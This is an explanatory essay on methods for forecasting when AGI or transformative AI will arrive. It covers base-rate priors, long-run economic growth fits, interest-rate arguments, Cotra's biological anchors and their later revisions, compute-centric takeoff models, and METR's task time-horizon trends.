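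He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. The price of computation had fallen about a hundred-billion-fold between 1956 and 2020, and he assumed that it would fall another hundredfold by 2036. He considered two budgets for the largest run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. If *N* is 300 and one doubling of research effort is worth five doublings of computation, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger. The smaller budget was too low, since AI companies were spending more than that on a single run well before 2026. His central estimate for this version was 15% after he included estimates of how much computation AGI might require, which also meant using a later start date.

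To combine the versions, Davidson gave calendar years, researcher-years and computation 30% of the weight each, and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how probable the failures so far were under each version. This greatly reduces the weight of versions that gave AGI a high chance of arriving early. Under Laplace's rule, 64 straight failures had a probability of only 1.5%, compared with 82% under the calendar-year version with *N* = 300. If the two had started with equal weight, Laplace's rule would now have about 2% of their combined weight.

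The mixture gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious settings give 1% by 2036, and more aggressive ones give 18%. Because Davidson set the weights by intuition, as he acknowledges, this range is more informative than the 8%. The range is still useful to a funder, because it suggests that someone who puts the chance of AGI within 16 years at one in a thousand needs a specific argument about AI, not just the general observation that big inventions are rare.

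One objection is that the chance of success cannot have been the same in 1957 as in 2020, because researchers first had to solve many problems in order. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These models gave much lower chances in the early decades, but their later estimates were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because someone who does not know how many steps are left has to allow for the possibility that only one is.

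### Extending the history of economic growth

Davidson's method treats AGI as one more hard invention. Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy instead covers the whole economy, using estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) that go back to 10,000 BC. For most of that time, the economy took many centuries to double, but in the late twentieth century it took only about 20 years.

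A simple equation for accelerating growth makes the growth rate *g* depend on output *Y*:

*g* = *aY*^*b*

If *b* is zero, growth is steady. If *b* is positive, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Mathematically, output becomes infinite after 1/(*b* × *g*) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. With *b* at 0.5 and growth at 3% a year, that is 67 years away.

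Roodman fitted a more elaborate version with random shocks, and its median date for the explosion was 2047. He took the result as a sign that steady growth is not the economy's natural long-run state, and that something would have to change to keep output from becoming infinite.

The date is much less well supported than the acceleration. World growth has not sped up over the past half century, although the curve implies it should have. If *b* is 0.5, an explosion in 2047 would have required growth of about 7% in 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

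The fit also provides no evidence about AI, since almost all the data come from before computers existed and would support the same curve if AI were impossible. To treat 2047 as an AI timeline, a forecaster has to assume that growth will return to its old pattern and that AI will be the reason.

Davidson argued for that in a separate report in 2021. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. The cycle weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI that could replace human workers, including researchers, might restore it, because a growing economy could build more AI just as it once fed more people. Davidson concluded that economic history gives no good reason to rule out "explosive growth", which he defined as at least 30% a year, this century. His argument counters the assumption that growth must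 stay at 2% or 3%, but it starts from the arrival of capable AI, so it cannot be used to estimate when such AI will arrive.

### What interest rates imply

Investors who expected growth of 30% a year would want to act on it now. In *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay that later won a first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to infer from interest rates whether investors expected anything of the kind. The initials stand for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect all public information. Their argument depends on an equation called the Ramsey rule:

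*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is time preference (how much people favour the present over the future), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so interest rates rise. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

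The prospect of extinction also raises rates, because *ρ* includes the risk of death. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year should be glad to borrow at any real rate below 100%, since there is a 50% chance they will never have to repay. Investors who expected transformative AI soon should therefore demand high interest whether they thought it would enrich people or kill them. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government debt was only 1.6%.

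Nobody is certain of either outcome, so Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. In the model, its arrival brings a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. They calculated how much various timelines should raise the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
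|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave transformative AI very little chance of arriving within ten years. The model supports this well, provided that investors had thought about the question and could act on their answer, because real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. The model is much less informative about moderate timelines. Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI by 2043 would add only 1.1 points to the rate, which is about the size of the model's error, since it predicts a rate of 2.8% with no AI at all. Real rates also rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, war and monetary policy. A funder therefore could not have told from bond yields whether investors agreed with Beckstead or had not considered AGI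 at all.

The historical support for the Ramsey rule is also fairly thin. Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, but they had data for only four countries, starting in 1985 at the earliest. Several earlier studies, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at close to 30% a year.

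### Why investors might expect AI without moving rates

A trader who expects transformative AI can bet on higher interest rates by selling borrowed government bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. But the bet pays only if other investors come to expect transformative AI before it arrives. After that, the winnings would be useless if AI had killed everyone and would hardly matter if it had made everyone rich. The trader may also have to carry losses for years while waiting for other investors to change their minds.

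Chow and colleagues replied that the trade fails completely only if AI takes off so suddenly that markets have no time to react. They estimated that $1 trillion or more was at stake in US government bonds, and doubted that professional investors would leave that much unclaimed. Their reply is reasonable if many investors have examined the question and disagree with the forecast, but much weaker if few have examined it.

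A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix about stock prices argued that few investors would try to estimate the risk of extinction. An analyst can earn a living by working out which shares are underpriced, but nobody pays one to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, and ordinary savers are unlikely to work it out themselves. Bond prices could then reflect inflation expectations efficiently while containing almost no information about extinction.

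The Ramsey rule also treats the whole population as one person. If AI made a small group enormously rich, everyone else might go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues thought this would dampen the rise in rates without preventing it, because wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and growth of 30% could hardly leave most people out. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), an abstract posted on the same blog, describes a formal model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

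### Watching yields when new models come out

Changes in yields are easier to interpret than their level, because many things that affect the level, such as an ageing population, barely change within a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how US bond yields moved when AI companies released new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if good news about AI leads investors to expect faster growth.

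Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some long-term bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI had moved earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and not statistically significant.

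To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. The chance of a result this extreme was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. A second method, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 8%. With a window of 30 trading days, the figures were 13% and 15%. The evidence that releases move yields is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 working paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, lends it some support because it had already found a fall.

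*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the result by separating open models, which anyone can download, from closed models, which companies do not release for download. Yields fell around releases of closed models, as in the original study, but rose around releases of open ones, a difference that is hard to explain by faster AI progress alone.

The simplest interpretation of the fall is that an average release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower. Another is that it lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both seem odd reactions to good news about AI, and other economists have offered explanations that do not require either. One is that AI may shift income towards wealthy people, who save more of it, and so increase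 demand for safe bonds. Kung and colleagues, whose work is covered in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI makes government debt safer because faster growth would improve public finances. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data cannot show which explanation is right.

Their study weakens the objection that bond investors have never thought about AI, which ought to help Chow and colleagues, but it also weakens the inference from low rates to long timelines. If good news about AI lowers yields, for whatever reason, investors could expect transformative AI soon even when yields are low. Wachter and Wachter (2026), whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, argue that technology companies' investment in AI implies high expected economic growth, though with large uncertainty. This differs from the expectation Chow and colleagues inferred from bonds. In a March 2026 interview for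 the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

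## How do forecasts based on computing power work?

Forecasts based on an account of how AI improves can start with the computation used in training, which is the easiest ingredient to measure. Ajeya Cotra took this approach in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model and when a developer could afford it, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

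In 2015, Muehlhauser gave very little weight to forecasts of when hardware equal to a brain would be affordable. These forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra also thought they were flawed, because the owner of such hardware still has to find a program that makes it intelligent, as Cotra told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021. In current AI, this search is the training run, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model performs well on a very large set of examples. Cotra's main addition was an estimate of how much computing power this search would take.

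### Requirement and affordability

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, each of them one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Developers can get further by buying more operations or by finding algorithms that need fewer of them, and effective compute combines the two:

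effective compute in year *t* = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since the base year

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion, a dollar buys 10^17 operations, and algorithms have become ten times as efficient since the base year. The effective compute is then 10^27 operations.

Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires, so the requirement is a probability distribution, in the same base year's algorithms. The forecast follows from comparing the two:

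P(enough computation by year *t*) = share of the requirement distribution that lies below effective compute in year *t*

Cotra used this as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. She thought transformative AI might come sooner, for instance if several specialised systems together had a transformative effect before anyone could train one general model. It might come later if developers could afford the computation but lacked the data or training environments.

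### What the brain contributes

The requirement is much the harder of the two to estimate, and Cotra started from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith had used four methods to estimate how powerful a computer would need to be to run the brain's software at its normal speed, if anybody had that software. Cotra adopted a central figure of 10^15 operations a second.

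One argument for that figure is based on counting synapses, the connections between neurons. A synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal seems equivalent to between one and ten operations. Neurons may also do complicated computation internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to make much difference to the total.

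People who reject the figure usually suspect that an organ as impressive as the brain must do more computation than that. Carlsmith examined many places where the extra computation could happen and found most of them implausible. Cotra still allowed that the figure could be off by a factor of about 100.

The estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, so it cannot give a date by itself. Cotra began by raising it tenfold overall. She raised it about a hundredfold because things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, and then lowered it tenfold because a transformative model could do without some human abilities.

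### The six anchors

Cotra then estimated the computation needed for training in six ways, each based on a different measure of how much "training" a human brain has had. She called these biological anchors. The table gives the median requirement and weight for each, as summarised by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median requirement, in operations with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
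|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model as powerful as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
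| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than any anchor suggests | Not stated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a human brain does by the time it is mature. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra thought this was far too low for a machine, because AI models take much longer than people to learn a task, and raised it to 10^28. Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 2022 and was not transformative, which supports her view that 10^24 is too low.

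The evolution anchor, at the other end of the table, covers all the computation that natural selection used to produce the brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time over more than a billion years, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight. A larger model has more parameters, and setting more parameters takes more examples, so the computation is

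operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. When a language model predicts the next word, feedback is almost immediate. A model that plays the video game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before getting feedback. If the only useful feedback on running a company came after a year, each example would require a year of experience. Cotra considered the horizon length one of her largest uncertainties, and moving from one of her three ranges to the next multiplies the median requirement by about 300.

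The genome anchor is based on the assumption that developers only have to find something as compact as the human genome, which is enough to specify how a baby's brain develops. Cotra gave this anchor a low weight because researchers do not build models that way, and the attempts she had looked at had not worked well.

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the forecast and attracted most of the criticism. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). Giving every anchor the same weight would have produced a similar median but a quite different chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. The early part of Cotra's distribution depends heavily on judgments such as the economic one she used, in part, to lower it. She reasoned that if a million dollars'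 worth of computation were enough to build transformative AI, somebody would almost certainly have done it already, but that if it took $30 billion, the odds that somebody would have were about even.

### From operations to years

Cotra forecast the three parts of effective compute from 2025 onwards. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a limit. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year until the limits begin to apply.

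The resulting chance that enough computation is available is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The table of anchors shows roughly where the 2050 figure comes from. At 3 × 10^34 operations, the three anchors that require the least computation are mostly within reach, which accounts for nearly 30%. Half of the medium-horizon anchor is also within reach, which adds 15%. The probability rises more slowly after that because the evolution anchor requires millions of times more computation and the last 10% of the weight is not assigned to any anchor.

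In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says that in 2020 she estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. This was somewhat above Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 10%, and outsiders could now see which numbers produced the estimate. Cotra told Filan that if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have shifted towards projects that take longer to produce results, such as work with high school students.

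The same model can give much later dates. It produced a 35% chance by 2070 with inputs from the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Cotra had warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her own estimates were "very much in flux".

### A worked example

A reader can do the calculation by hand if the requirement follows a single bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. Suppose the median requirement is 10^33 operations, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. Suppose also that the largest training run today is equivalent to 5 × 10^26 operations with the same base year's algorithms, and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

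The run is 6.3 powers of ten short of the median. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.176 powers of ten, so it reaches the median after 6.3/1.176, or about 5.4 years. After three years it is 1.7 × 10^30, which is 2.8 powers of ten, or 0.92 standard deviations, below the median. About 18% of a bell curve lies below that point, so there is about an 18% chance that three years is enough.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to reach the median requirement | Chance of having enough within three years | Extra years if the median requirement is 1,000 times higher |
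|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 15.8 | 4% | 7.5 |
| 15-fold | 5.4 | 18% | 2.6 |
| 30-fold | 4.3 | 27% | 2.0 |

The 18% is too high because about 1.8% of the curve lies below 5 × 10^26, a level developers in this example have already reached without producing transformative AI. Removing that part and scaling up the rest to total 100% lowers the figure to 16%.

The last column of the table shows how much an error about the brain matters at different growth rates. At Cotra's rate, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the median date by seven and a half years, but at 15-fold growth it moves the date by less than three. Fast growth makes the requirement, which is the least certain number in the model, less important, and makes the growth rate very important. Doubling growth from 15-fold to 30-fold, though, brings the median forward by only about a year.

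### AI that speeds up AI research

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which Open Philanthropy published, lets growth rates rise as AI becomes able to do research, whereas Cotra set hers in advance. Davidson links each level of effective compute to a share of the economy's tasks that AI could perform. In his model, AI systems do a share of hardware and software research alongside people, which speeds up the research. Effective compute then grows faster, and the next AI systems can do a larger share. Investors also increase their spending sharply once they see what AI could earn.

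Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's estimate as about three years, which implies average growth of about 20-fold a year. The difference comes from the feedback from automation and the extra investment.

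Most of the acceleration comes late, when AI already does most of the research. Suppose, as a simplification, that every research task is necessary and that AI does its share instantly. If AI does 20% of the work, the rest still takes 80% of the original time, so research goes only 1.25 times as fast. At 80% it goes five times as fast, and at 95% twenty times.

Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on the returns to research. Davidson's starting value for software is 1.25, meaning that each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Their extra work yields more than one further doubling, so progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit. If returns were below 1, each round would yield less than the one before. The argument assumes that a shortage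 of chips for experiments does not slow the researchers down, which is far from certain.

According to Astral Codex Ten, accounting for software that improves itself moved the forecast's median date from 2053 to 2043, before any changes to the basic trends.

Epoch AI has since built models that change other parts of the method. The Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces comparisons with the brain with scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computation used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. The better the model predicts, the longer a passage a judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. A model whose writing stayed indistinguishable over the length of a scientific paper could presumably do the thinking behind the paper, so the computation needed to train it sets a rough upper limit on the requirement. GATE, from 2025, changes how spending is modeled.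 Simulated investors decide how much of the economy's output to put into AI based on what they expect automation to earn, and the added output then pays for more computation. But the user still has to choose how much effective compute full automation requires, and that choice affects the forecast as much as it did in Cotra's model.

### Does the brain constrain the algorithm?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects forecasting AI from computing power. It is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Moravec used a study of the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations a second, then extrapolated when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, close to when he had forecast, but strong AI did not follow.

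Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, Moravec could extrapolate only the first. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because people understand less about how brains compute.

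He also thought that estimates of the computing power required would tend to be too high if they assumed today's methods, because researchers keep learning and look for the most efficient route. Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress for this reason. Yudkowsky replied that by 2040 researchers would be using an entirely different method, and that steady improvement in the old one does not describe such a change well.

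Cotra had accepted part of this in the report. She thought her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI by later dates, because the field would probably have found other routes by then, and overestimated the chance by early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is more useful as a rough latest date than as a prediction. Karnofsky similarly agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds, as he wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

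Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's 2020 forecast because its date of 2050 exactly fit a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Later versions of her method don't fit the rule. By 2022 her own median had moved to 2040, and a version with data up to 2025 gives about 2030. Because the predicted date has moved earlier as time has passed, a habit of saying "thirty years" cannot explain the current results, though it may have influenced the 2020 forecast.

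AI progress since 2020 has favoured Cotra's method. Astral Codex Ten observes that it has come largely from bigger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency, without the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. His conclusion that 2050 was too late now looks right, though the reason is that deep learning paid off quickly, which he had also considered possible.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, contends that this is too lenient on Cotra. It argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong, so Yudkowsky's point about method stands. That verdict is premature, because nobody will know the requirement until somebody has met it. Astral Codex Ten's opposite claim, that the anchors match how far AI seems to have come, is not much better supported, because Cotra's distribution covered about 22 powers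 of ten and would look consistent with almost any rate of progress.

### How the inputs turned out

Growth rates are easier to check. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compares the starting values in Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. In the original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, the same rate that the trends in Cotra's report imply after 2025. In Epoch AI's data, it grew about 12-fold a year, because the computation in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Astral Codex Ten uses slightly lower figures, which give 10.7-fold growth.

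Cotra was nearly right about spending up to 2025 and about the price of computation. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the one of her four main inputs on which she admitted spending the least time. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match the best classifier of 2012 had halved about every 16 months. An earlier study by Katja Grace of six kinds of algorithm suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. Both studies concerned narrow tasks with clear measures of success. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years.

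| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Time to halve the computation needed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Grace, six kinds of algorithm | 13 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 24 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, as used by Crox | About 8 months | 3-fold |
| Crox's fast case | Under 4 months | 10-fold |

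Her adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy gains in image classification, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

The current estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year is highly uncertain. Crox suggests that progress might have risen to tenfold or more with models trained to reason at length, but warns that efficiency is much harder to measure than computation. Gains found on one generation of models may not carry over to the next, and better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on computation. If computation grows four- or fivefold a year, a threefold algorithmic gain gives total growth of 12- to 15-fold, and a tenfold gain gives 40- to 50-fold. Forecasters therefore have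 to consider both of the fast rows in the worked example.

An error in a growth rate matters more the longer the forecast runs. Over ten years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 10^4, while growth of 12-fold a year multiplies it by about 10^11. Before the retrospectives, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had treated such rates as fixed numbers when they should have been distributions. Her anchors allowed for enormous uncertainty about how much compute would be required, but readers who wanted to see the effect of faster algorithmic progress had to change the setting by hand. Partly for this reason, the report gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, which is now the central estimate of an updated model.

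Crox got that result by making two changes. The first replaced the growth rates, which moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The second, which is more debatable, replaced the computing requirement. Crox estimated that the leading models of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with a central estimate of 2.5%. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in computation, so Crox could estimate the requirement by counting up from existing models. This cut it from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, assuming 2022 algorithms. The two changes together gave a date of late 2028, and Crox's overall average, after allowing for slower growth and other scenarios, was 2030.

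Counting from existing models answers Yudkowsky's objection better than refining the brain estimate could, because biology no longer enters the calculation directly. But the new starting point also depends on judgment. Crox concedes that the share of research tasks models can already do is hard to establish, and the size of the gap between that share and all the tasks is Davidson's estimate. In the most aggressive scenario, where models could already do 10% of the tasks in 2024 and the gap was only 4.5 powers of ten, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026. That looks very unlikely with less than three months left. The conservative scenario gives about 2036.

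The dates also refer to slightly different events. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles in about two and a half years. Many people who now expect AGI around 2030 have a lower threshold in mind. Her date of 2050 is very hard to defend as a forecast of AGI, but someone who expects slow adoption, or shortages of robots and power stations, could still expect transformative AI, as she defined it, around then.

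### When growth in computation slows

Recent growth in effective compute has depended on increases in spending that cannot continue at this rate for long. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that spending has grown 2.6-fold a year. If that continued for the 5.4 years in the worked example, the cost of the largest training run would rise about 170-fold, for example from $1 billion to $170 billion. Crox expects this pace to become unaffordable around 2030 unless AGI is clearly very close, because each leading company would by then need hundreds of billions of dollars for training and about as much again to serve its customers. Physical limits come somewhat later. GPT-4 used about 3 × 10^25 operations, and Crox estimates that energy supply would limit training runs to about 10^29, while data and chip production would become serious obstacles at about 10^30.

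A slowdown would change the shape of the forecast as well as its median. Suppose growth in the worked example stays at 15-fold for five years and then drops to 2.5-fold. The fifth year adds about 15 percentage points to the chance that developers have enough computation, and the sixth adds only about 5. Forecasters who rely on this method therefore put an unusually large share of their probability on the years before spending levels off. If those years pass without transformative AI, they should expect a long wait for the remaining computation, unless a new method makes it unnecessary.

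## What do trends in AI performance imply?

A forecast based on computing power has to assume how much transformative AI will need. Forecasters can avoid part of that problem by tracking what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. Most of these forecasters start from the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's chart of the trend has spread far beyond specialists, often with the suggestion that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

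### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins by timing people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people with relevant expertise attempted two collections of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 shorter tasks. The shortest took about a second and the longest about 16 hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives its chance of success at any task length:

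P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which makes *k* about 1. With that value, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to 1 hour 47 minutes, and 99% of the time only on those under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore of little use to a company that needs reliable work without supervision.

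According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the group chose task length as its measure of difficulty because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing any single step. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster. A 16-hour horizon doesn't apply to 16-hour jobs in general, because the tasks are nearly all software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, but often with poorer data.

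### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The first four figures below come from that revision, and the last two come from later measurements on METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
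| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months. A doubling time of 196 days implies 3.6-fold growth a year, compared with 8-fold at four months and 17-fold at 89 days.

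Some of the fast growth in AI time horizons around 2024 may have been unusually easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes the relationship is close to linear. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this effect can account for some of the growth around 2024 but not for the growth since.

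Growth may also slow because developers cannot keep expanding one kind of training at the recent rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, attributes the pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but raising its share from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase that they cannot repeat. The essay expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but its median estimate for the arrival of AGI was still only three years away.

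### What the trend implies for longer tasks

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes another 3.6 doublings. The table counts from March 2026, about when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Months to a one-month horizon | Date | Months to a one-year horizon | Date |
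|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | January 2027 | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 | Spring 2027 | 28 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | 22 | January 2028 | 45 | Late 2029 |

Choosing a one-year threshold instead of a one-month threshold adds between 10 and 23 months to a forecast. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds two more doublings, or another 6 to 13 months, if *k* stays at 1. Both choices depend on what a forecaster thinks AI must be able to do before it can, for instance, replace a company's programmers, not on how fast AI is improving.

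The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, because so few were long enough. The January revision increased the number of long tasks only from 14 to 31. Changing the task set can move a score noticeably. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who works at METR, was still discussing a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, half an hour below the revised figure.

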